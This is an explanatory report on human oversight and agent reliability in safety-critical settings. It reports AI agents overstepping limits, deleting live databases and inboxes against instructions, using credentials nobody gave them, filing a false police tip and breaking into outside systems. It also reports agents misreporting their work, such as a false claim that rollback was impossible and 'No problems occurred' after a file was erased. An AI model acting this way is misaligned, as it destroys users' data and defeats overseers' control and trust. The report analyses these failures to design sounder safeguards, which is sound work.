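# Human oversight and the reliability of AI systems in safety-critical settings

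## The problem and the engineering terms it needs

Human oversight of AI means that a person can approve, watch or stop what an AI system does. It matters most for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools to take actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file or changing a setting on a machine. Organisations often give agents this power because they assume that a person "in the loop" will catch the worst mistakes. In a safety-critical setting, where a wrong action can injure people or cut off a service they depend on, that assumption may be the only justification for letting the agent act.

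A reliability engineer would treat the human overseer as one more safeguard and ask how often it fails, which nobody knows for most deployments. One of the few measurements comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post about its coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They were not guarding their own systems, and a control-room operator might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing such prompts with an automated check. Even so, the refusal rate is far below what most people would expect from the phrase "a human approves every action." Telling an agent to ask first may give no protection. Fortune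 (2026) reported that in February 2026 an agent began deleting the inbox of a safety director at Meta despite instructions to confirm before acting.

### How an agent acts

The model in an agent only produces output, usually text, and a program around it turns some of that output into action. The program sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model's reply contains a tool call, such as a request to delete a file. The program runs the call and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer.

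Permission checks should run after an agent requests an action and before that action is executed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes such a check under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A separate program can sit between the agent and the tool, read each call, and then forward it, block it or ask a person to decide. A block there holds whatever the model produces next. An instruction in the prompt can't guarantee this, because it is only more text for the model to process. Yan also notes that no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description cover everything the tool does, so whoever approves a call may not know its full effects.

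The approver is the person or model that must accept an action before the program carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the older default, in which Claude Code asked the user before running commands or changing files. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have instead sent each tool call to an automated classifier. Users can also write rules in advance, but these tend to return the decision to the user. In Yan's experiment, people without software backgrounds could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

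The model is only one possible source of failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to the wrong repair even though no single component seems to have failed. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that engineers cannot assess technical and human reliability separately.

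### Approving, supervising and reviewing

"A human in the loop" can describe quite different jobs. The person may approve each action, so the agent waits until they say yes. They may supervise, watching or checking in now and then while the agent works, and step in if something seems wrong. Or they may review afterwards, by reading the record or inspecting the finished work.

In practice, these jobs differ in what happens when the person does nothing. The action goes ahead if a supervisor does nothing, but not if an approver does nothing. A reviewer is too late to prevent the action and can only reverse it, where that is possible, and deal with the cause before the system acts again.

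The same person may do more than one of these jobs in a day. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* supervises three or four parallel agent sessions, checking in when he needs to. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each review himself. He makes that switch deliberately, but people also change roles without intending to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. An organisation whose procedures require approval may therefore be getting something closer to occasional supervision.

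### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is what a system can do, usually measured by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Reliability is a stricter requirement, which Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines under *reliability of an item* as the ability to perform as required, without failing, for a stated time under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim about an AI system is valid only once somebody has defined failure, described the operating conditions and documented the evidence. That evidence may stop being valid whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes.

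Two agents with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose that agent A always succeeds at the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of success at every task, every time. Both average 80%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer a measure that tells them apart. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task, its consistency on that task is

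(2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. The value is 1 when every task always comes out the same way and 0 when every task is a coin toss. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. B is arguably the more capable of the two, since there is no task it cannot do, yet its chance of getting any one task right five times running is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An operator can keep A away from the 20 tasks it fails. With B there is no telling which run will go wrong. (The measure ignores whether the outcome is good: an agent that always failed would also score 1.)

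Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer-service work and barely at all on open-ended assistant tasks. Newer models may be more reliable, but a higher benchmark score would not be enough to show it.

A third property is safety, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, writes in a column for Communications of the ACM that a chemical plant may produce its chemicals very reliably while polluting everything around it. Conversely, an email agent that refuses every task is safe but useless. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability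 score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

Leveson raises a broader objection that bears on any attempt to quantify oversight. Virtually every accident she has examined, she writes, involved a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident would not happen. Such assessments mostly count random hardware failures, assume that the failures are independent, and combine the results. Software and people do not fail this way. This is a strong argument against multiplying guessed probabilities and trusting the result. It has less force against counting, because the number of testers who approved a dangerous command is an observation, even if it holds only for the conditions of the test. The assumption of independence remains the weak point. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when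 several safeguards fail together for one shared reason, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together.

### Faults, failures and safeguards

At a waterworks where an AI agent adjusts the chemical dosing, somebody might enter the wrong units in the description of a pump tool. That mistake is a fault, and it may lie dormant for months. When the agent uses the description to calculate a dose, the wrong number in its working data is an error. When the pump delivers the wrong dose, that is a failure, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. They add that the specification itself may be wrong, so a system can meet it exactly and still fail.

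A violation is an action outside the agent's authority, whether or not harm follows. If the agent sets the right dose on a pump it had no permission to touch, that is still a violation. If the agent sets a poor dose within its permitted range, that is a different kind of failure.

A safeguard is anything intended to prevent or limit harm when something else goes wrong, such as a person, a device or a rule enforced by software. A demand is an occasion when the safeguard has to work, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't. If a safeguard faces D demands a year and fails on each with probability p, it fails D × p times a year on average. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions of this kind, sorts the required reliability into four bands called safety integrity levels.

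The same arithmetic applies to people. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts the operator as part of the safety system wherever a safety function depends on the operator taking action. The share of dangerous actions that an approver or monitor lets through is usually called its miss rate. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers let through 910 of 1,053 dangerous actions, a miss rate of 86.4%.

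An interlock makes an action impossible unless stated conditions hold, whatever the operator or the agent attempts. At the waterworks, it could be a pump controller that cannot accept a dose above a fixed limit. HSE distinguishes interlocks, which prevent a hazardous control action, from trips, which detect that the plant has already left its safe limits and bring it back. Usage varies, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) glossary entry *Interlock* covers both. An approval prompt is neither, because one click lets the action proceed.

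An override is a person taking back control from an automatic system, including by stopping it. A bypass disables or goes around a safeguard, temporarily or permanently. The process industries often treat the two as the same; for example, the glossary of EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, lists override, bypass and inhibit as a single entry. That would be confusing for AI agents, since an override adds human control and a bypass may remove it. Using the Claude Code setting that turns off all permission prompts, for instance, is a bypass.

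### Failures that nobody sees

A broken safeguard does the most damage when everyone believes it works. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* separates safe failures, which can shut a plant down needlessly, from dangerous failures, which may stop the safeguard from working when it is needed. A dangerous failure is called undetected if the equipment's own diagnostics do not reveal it. The longer the plant runs, the more likely it is that such a failure has occurred, so the probability of failure on demand rises until someone finds and repairs the fault.

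An agent's violation is silent if neither the agent nor any safeguard reports it when it happens. The agent keeps working and everything looks normal. The term can mislead readers who know the older literature, because Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean that the system delivers nothing at all, which users tend to notice.

An undetected violation is worse than a detected one of equal severity. Suppose the wrong units in a tool description lead the agent to exceed its authorised dose. If an alarm sounds, staff correct the dose and look for the cause. Without an alarm, the dose and the tool description both stay wrong, and the error can recur. A fault that causes r violations a month and goes unnoticed for m months causes r × m violations in that time. The safeguard that missed the first violation will probably miss the others for the same reason, and nobody knows to repair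 it.

A log with no refusals or incidents also doesn't distinguish an agent that commits no violations from an approver who misses every one. Even an accurate count of incidents is of little use by itself. Pan and colleagues insist on recording exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work, because an agent that commits five violations in a thousand actions is very different from one that commits five in a million.

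### The waterworks in figures

The waterworks and all its figures are invented. The fractions are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

The agent makes 200 dosing changes a day, or 73,000 a year. One change in 1,000 is a violation, which gives 73 violations a year. One violation in 100 is dangerous if nothing stops it, in the sense that it could harm the people who drink the water. The expected number of dangerous violations in a year is therefore

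200 × 365 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.73

This rate is an average, and violations may cluster. A single bad tool description could cause a dozen in one afternoon, with none for months afterwards. It is also the rate before any safeguard acts. An approver who checks all 73,000 changes each year has, on average, fewer than one dangerous change to find.

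## What failures in everyday AI tools can and cannot predict

A waterworks about to install its first AI agent has no accident record of its own. The best-documented failures come from coding assistants, an email helper and the companies that test new models. The usual harm is lost data. In three cases, the people affected recorded enough detail for an engineer to examine which safeguard they were relying on, why it did not act, and what the agent reported.

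### Replit's code freeze, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app for it with the AI agent on Replit, a browser-based coding platform, mostly by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. The live database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told the agent several times in writing that a code freeze was in force and that it must not change anything without his permission.

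According to SaaStr, some database queries came back empty on the ninth day, and the agent ran commands that wiped the live data. The freeze was only an instruction, so it did not stop the agent. SaaStr concluded that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit also used a single database for development and live data, though Lemkin had assumed that development work could not touch the live records.

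The agent's replies afterwards mixed true and false information. When questioned, it confirmed that it had deleted everything in breach of the freeze, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, which followed Lemkin's posts day by day. It also said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data himself, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that reverses database changes too. SaaStr calls the false statement deception, but it also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollback, which would explain the error just as well. Anyone who believed the statement might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged it.

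Within days Replit began separating development and live databases automatically. It also promised a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger remedy because it protects the live data whatever the agent outputs, provided the agent has no other route to that data.

### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

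Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts. It handled a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then gave it her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting email in bulk. Yue asked what it was doing and, over the next three minutes, told it three times to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, and it kept executing commands until she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and a screenshot of the exchange.

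The safeguard was Yue's approval, and no software outside the model enforced it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a step known as compaction. According to Yue, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary omitted the instruction to wait for her approval. The test inbox was apparently too small to do so, in which case weeks of good results there could not have revealed the problem.

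The agent's own account does not fit this explanation, but it can't settle whether the instruction was lost. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue's question restated the rule, so the model could have given this reply even if it had lost the original instruction. The remedy depends on which happened. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and the agent said it had now written the rule there. That should help if the instruction was lost, but it would do much less if the model still had the instruction and acted against it. A record of the exact text the model received just before the first deletion would show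 whether the instruction was still there.

### PocketOS's database, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted company data on April 24, 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string of characters that lets software act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. The volume, which took nine seconds to delete, turned out to hold the live database.

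Crane had relied on several safeguards. Written rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but these were only text. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He also expected backups to survive the loss of a database, but Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to change their mind about deleting a volume, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately without asking for confirmation.

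Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane says that every token had full authority, but Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. He also writes that Railway has recovered the database and keeps off-site disaster backups of customers' data. Crane published about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could find was three months old and his customers had no booking records for people arriving to collect cars. Railway later confirmed the recovery to Live Science, as reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, so the permanent loss Crane feared did not happen.

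When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as a confession, but Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation. The explanation may well be right, but an accusing question prompted it. An engineer should give it less weight than the command, the token's permissions and the behaviour of Railway's interface, none of which depend on what the agent wrote afterwards.

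### What 290 reports add

These three cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider set of 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. Most of the reports (205) were issues that users had filed on GitHub, where developers track software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm appeared in 158 reports, a demonstrated attack in 49, and a flaw with no demonstrated effect in 83.

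The researchers labelled 100 of the 290 reports by hand and had an AI agent label all of them. They compared its labels with their own on those 100, reviewed the rest, and refined the definitions as they went. A report could have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Where the cause lay | Reports (of 290) | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instruction not followed (56); instruction planted by an attacker (21) |
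| The program around the model | 218 | Guardrail failed (147); policy too rigid (130) |
| The user's review | 105 | User approved everything automatically (80); prompt did not show the effect (31) |

Yue's case is one of the 56 reports of instructions that a model did not follow. In 38 of these the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the text the model could see. Some reports involved both. Zhong and colleagues note that a better model alone cannot fix the second problem.

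The program around the model contributed to more reports than the model did. In 77 cases a restriction covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its command line, so an agent that could not open a file with those tools opened it from the command line. In 52 cases a filter judged commands by their wording. Such a filter can block the usual command for deleting a file but miss a line of Python that deletes it too. The PocketOS failure was a larger example of the same problem, in which a check covered one route but not another that led to the same result. The researchers then built a filesystem that controls the effects of an agent's actions instead.

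The share of reports attributed to faults in the program may be too high, because the reports come from GitHub, where people report software faults. Someone who finds a gap in a permission system is likely to report it there even if nothing bad has happened. It is less obvious that a model misreading a request should be reported there. The counts show that each of these causes occurs, but their ranking may partly reflect where the researchers looked.

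Zhong and colleagues also recorded how the agent reacted, where a report of harm or attack made this clear. In 68% of these reports, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Replit's agent fits both of the last two groups, because it admitted the deletion but was wrong about the remedy.

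Where the reports showed when the user found out, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share of unnoticed harm could be much larger, because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. The study includes the last group only because security researchers found those cases, which were mostly thefts of passwords and keys. Of the cases in the study with a known outcome, 40% ended in some permanent loss.

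### What developers found in their own tests

Developers can search their own records for events that no user complained about. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of these events. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

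Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) draws on Anthropic's report to describe a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide, and the model submitted a false tip from a supposed witness through a police tip line. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) also lists a federal form that an agent submitted although it had been told not to. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that models also filed visa forms during tests.

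The police department said the tip, dated July 18, went to spam and never reached an investigator. It called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. As at PocketOS, another organisation limited the damage. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

More serious events have also occurred in testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a days-long attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

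### How nuclear regulators learn from minor events

Industries that rarely have severe accidents face a similar problem, since they must learn from events that did little or no harm. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at about 9% of full power, and the operators isolated the valve after about twenty minutes. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor close to full power. The operators took more than two hours to isolate it, and part of the core melted.

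The Davis-Besse event was a precursor, a minor event that shares part of its causal path with a severe accident. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme to find such events and measure how close they came to a severe accident. Its analysts start from a risk model of the plant, which sets out the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed in the model and leave every other safeguard at its ordinary probability of failure, even if it worked during the event, because it might not work next time. They then calculate the probability of core damage given the event.

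In the simplest case only one path leads to the accident, and n safeguards remain on it. If they fail independently, with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, then

P(severe accident | event) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A real analysis adds up the probabilities of many paths to core damage and allows for common-cause failures. The Commission generally treats an event as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. No accident followed, but analysts put the added probability of core damage at about six in a thousand, which made the event a significant precursor.

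Under this approach, actual harm is a poor guide to an event's importance. An event with no casualties can rank near the top if only one weak safeguard was left, and a damaging one can rank low if several strong safeguards remained.

### Moving the PocketOS failure to a waterworks

The deletion of PocketOS's bookings is a precursor to an accident at a critical plant only in the causal steps they would share: an agent meets an obstacle, finds a credential that nobody meant it to use, and takes a drastic action with it. The consequences would differ, because losing the bookings could not poison anyone.

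Suppose that this happens at the invented waterworks. Two readings disagree, so the agent searches for a way to correct them, finds a maintenance password in an old file and uses it to order an extreme chemical dose. An analyst would mark as failed both the written instruction to stay within limits and the restrictions on the agent's own account. Three safeguards remain. The pump controller refuses doses above a fixed limit. An analyser downstream stops the pump if the concentration is too high. An operator tests a sample by hand before the water leaves the storage tank. With invented failure probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, the chance that the dose reaches the public is

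1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Now suppose that the maintenance password also lets its holder change the controller's limit and the analyser's alarm setting. If an agent changes both to get its correction through, it disables two of the three safeguards and leaves only the hand test. The chance then rises to 1 in 10. The equipment is the same as before, so this thousandfold increase comes from the password's wider permissions.

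Crane's token had this property, because the action that deleted the database also made its backups unavailable to him. Railway could still recover the data, but its safeguards may not cover every similar mistake. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database, but not the volume itself, asked for the same kind of recovery. A reply called the two situations "very different", since Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume through its own interface.

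Multiplying the probabilities that each safeguard fails gives a sound estimate only if the safeguards fail independently, and Leveson's criticism of probabilistic risk assessment applies to that assumption. The analyst's list is useful even without the numbers, because filling it in requires someone to find out what the password gives access to.

### Why the reports do not give a rate

The public reports can't show how often agents do such things, because nobody knows how many agent sessions the reports came from. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The 290 reports on files came from products with millions of users, but the number of sessions is unknown there too. More reports next year could mean that agents had become worse, that more agents were in use, or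 that more people were willing to report incidents.

An incident rate can mislead even when the number of cases searched is known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches of the company's records for cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the model might have had internet access, and it found three incidents, or one in 47,000 transcripts. A fourth incident later came to light in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe as the same four incidents, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is some 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave the model little opportunity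 to break into outside systems. All four incidents occurred in tests from a single outside supplier, where a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. An operator who wants a rate for an agent with real access to real equipment should count only the occasions on which the agent had that access.

Selective reporting also distorts the public record. The AI Incident Database's entry on Yue's inbox, *Incident 1542* (2026), rests on one news report, and the editors created it almost four months after the event. If the victim had been less newsworthy than a safety director at Meta, there might be no entry. Some victims don't know they were affected. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

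Some safety managers would use a fixed ratio in place of the missing rate. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1931 that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and arrived at a ratio of 1 serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. If such a ratio held for AI agents, an operator could predict how often disasters would happen by counting minor failures, such as deleted files.

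There is little reason to expect that it would. Heinrich's and Bird's ratios disagree with each other. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, argued in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records are not available, and that reducing minor accidents does not reduce severe ones in proportion. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The independent panel that BP set up afterwards found that the company had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refining processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a drop in falls was weak evidence about the chance of an explosion.

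Heinrich's idea is more defensible when the minor and severe events share a cause. A driver who often brakes late will have many near misses and perhaps one crash, so counting the near misses helps estimate the risk of a crash. Precursor analysis keeps this insight but drops the universal ratio. By that standard, an agent at a waterworks that uses a password nobody gave it should be investigated even if it only changes a harmless setting. A hundred badly worded shift summaries from the same agent may be no help in estimating the chance of a dangerous dose.

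Critical plants also have physical safeguards that a start-up lacks. A relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the software commands, a small pump cannot deliver a huge dose, and a tank of limited size runs dry. Applying the PocketOS outcome directly to a waterworks would ignore these safeguards and probably overstate the danger. However, plants have less protection after harm occurs. Railway could restore a deleted database, but a utility cannot take back water that people have drunk.

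### What carries over

Incidents with everyday AI tools are good evidence of how failures can happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can find and use a credential nobody gave it, even without data on how often this happens. An engineer then has to inspect the plant to establish whether the same path exists there.

At the waterworks, the PocketOS case is a reason to search every file the agent can read for passwords and tokens, and to list what each one gives access to, including the settings of other safeguards. The Replit case is a reason to check that the agent's practice system is separate from the live pumps, and that staff can find the recovery procedure without asking the agent. Given Yue's experience, an operator should test the agent in sessions as long as the real ones, because a short trial may never trigger compaction. The false police tip is a warning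 that a list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers thought of.

Some failure mechanisms will last longer than others. Crane stresses that he was using Anthropic's flagship model and had given it explicit safety rules. A newer model might follow those rules more reliably, so an agent breaking them in April 2026 is weak evidence about how often its successors will. But the token's permissions did not depend on which model used it. Similarly, a password that grants too much access, left in a file at the waterworks, will still be there after the next model upgrade, and a more capable agent may be better at finding it.

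The operator still needs to know how often the agent will attempt such violations, and incidents elsewhere in which inboxes and databases were lost can't be used to calculate that rate. The operator has to measure violations as a share of all actions, using this agent or one set up the same way.

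## Defining a violation and setting a tolerable rate

To count violations, an operator needs a definition that two people reading the same log would apply the same way. "The agent exceeded its authority" is too vague. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact form, the authorisation contract, and uses it in a benchmark named AuthorizationBench.

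A contract contains the user's instruction in ordinary language, completion criteria for judging whether the agent did the job, and forbidden actions, which are specific things that the agent could do but the user did not authorise. After each run, an AI judge compares the record with the completion criteria and, separately, with the forbidden actions. In one task, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent completed the task by reporting the correct fix, but it committed a violation along the way by posting the user's sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

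### A contract for the waterworks agent

For the invented waterworks, a contract for one night shift might look like this:

| Part | Text | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Keep chlorine at the tank outlet between 0.4 and 0.6 milligrams per litre by adjusting pump 2 | The task as staff typed it |
| Completion criterion | Chlorine stays in that range for the whole shift | Outlet analyser's record |
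| Forbidden action | Setting pump 2 above 3 litres an hour | Pump controller's log |
| Forbidden action | Changing an alarm setting or a controller limit | Control system's log |
| Forbidden action | Logging in with any account except the agent's own | Login records |
| Forbidden action | Changing anything else in the control system | Control system's log |

Each forbidden action is defined by something a machine records, so nobody has to judge whether a dose was "unusual". Violations are also judged separately from task success. An agent that keeps the chlorine in range all night by using a maintenance password has completed the task but committed a violation. If the river water changes suddenly and the agent can't keep up, it has failed at the task without committing a violation.

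The last row is a catch-all. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge detects only the actions listed in a contract, and the false police tip showed what a list can leave out. A definition can instead start from what is allowed. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, count an action as overeager if

action ∉ A, and the action changes something or reads a sensitive location

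where A is the set of actions that the user authorised, explicitly or by implication. This works well for a dosing agent, because A is small. It would be much harder to write down A for an office assistant.

The operator also has to decide what counts as one violation. Suppose the agent raises an alarm setting once and then makes 20 dosing changes that the old setting would have caught. AuthorizationBench counts runs with at least one violation, so the whole episode would count once. The waterworks figure of 1 in 1,000 is a share of dosing changes, so each of the 20 would count if it broke the contract. Either rule works if the operator applies it consistently. Commands that the pump controller refuses should also count, because each one is a demand on the controller.

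### Why harmless violations belong in the count

The waterworks counts all violations because those that hurt somebody would be too rare to track. It expects 73 violations a year, of which 0.73 are dangerous, and the safeguards should stop nearly all of the dangerous ones. If the agent's violation rate tripled, the year would most likely still pass without harm, but the rise from 73 violations to 219 would be obvious.

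Zhang and colleagues labelled each task by whether the forbidden action would directly cause harm, such as lost data, lost money or a privacy breach. An evaluation based only on direct harm would have missed 481 of the 1,315 runs with violations (36.6%), because they came from tasks where the forbidden action would not directly cause harm.

An operator would still learn little from these violations if agents were careless only when nothing was at stake. The researchers tested this with 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action caused direct harm. Agents committed violations in 17.9% of runs with harm at stake and 20.8% of runs without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). One of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, committed violations less often when harm was at stake. The other three showed no clear difference, which suggests that their harmless violations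 are a reasonable guide to their harmful ones.

### How often agents exceed their authority

AuthorizationBench is based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding what a user had authorised. The researchers rebuilt each case as a task in a simulated environment, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation to reach 286 tasks. The agent could always finish the job properly, but nothing technical stopped it from taking the forbidden action. Four models attempted every task in each of three agent programs, at low and high reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it acts). This gave 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

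Agents committed a violation in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's agent program. Runs that completed the task had nearly the same violation rate, 19.1%, as runs overall. More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. High effort lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0% to 13.9% but raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2% to 19.6%.

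The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, about 47% of the combinations of task and configuration would show at least one violation in three runs, but only 24.3% did. Violations therefore tend to recur in the same combinations, so an operator with a limited testing budget would probably learn more by testing many different situations than by repeating a few.

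Agents could also put questions to a simulated user, who refused any forbidden action they proposed. The violation rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of work. It is still only a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask, and the tasks that prompted questions may have differed in other ways. In 214 of the 313 violating runs where the agent contacted the user, it first did so after the first violation, too late to prevent it.

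These rates come from situations that the researchers chose to tempt an agent to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a forbidden shortcut that is quicker than the permitted route. A dosing agent that makes mostly routine changes would probably do much better. The benchmark also measures violations per run, which can include up to 35 steps, while the waterworks counts single dosing changes. The benchmark's 19.2% therefore neither contradicts nor supports the assumed 1 in 1,000.

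### Overeager coding agents

Qu and colleagues studied coding agents given harmless requests. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four agent products in this example deleted the credentials.

The researchers recorded the agents' commands and tool calls, and compared the files before and after each run. They then used fixed rules, with no AI judge, to determine whether the agent had overstepped. When two people checked a sample of 50 runs, they found no violation that the rules had missed, but they disagreed with 6 of the 25 flags. For an operator, false alarms are probably better than missed violations, since somebody can review a false alarm.

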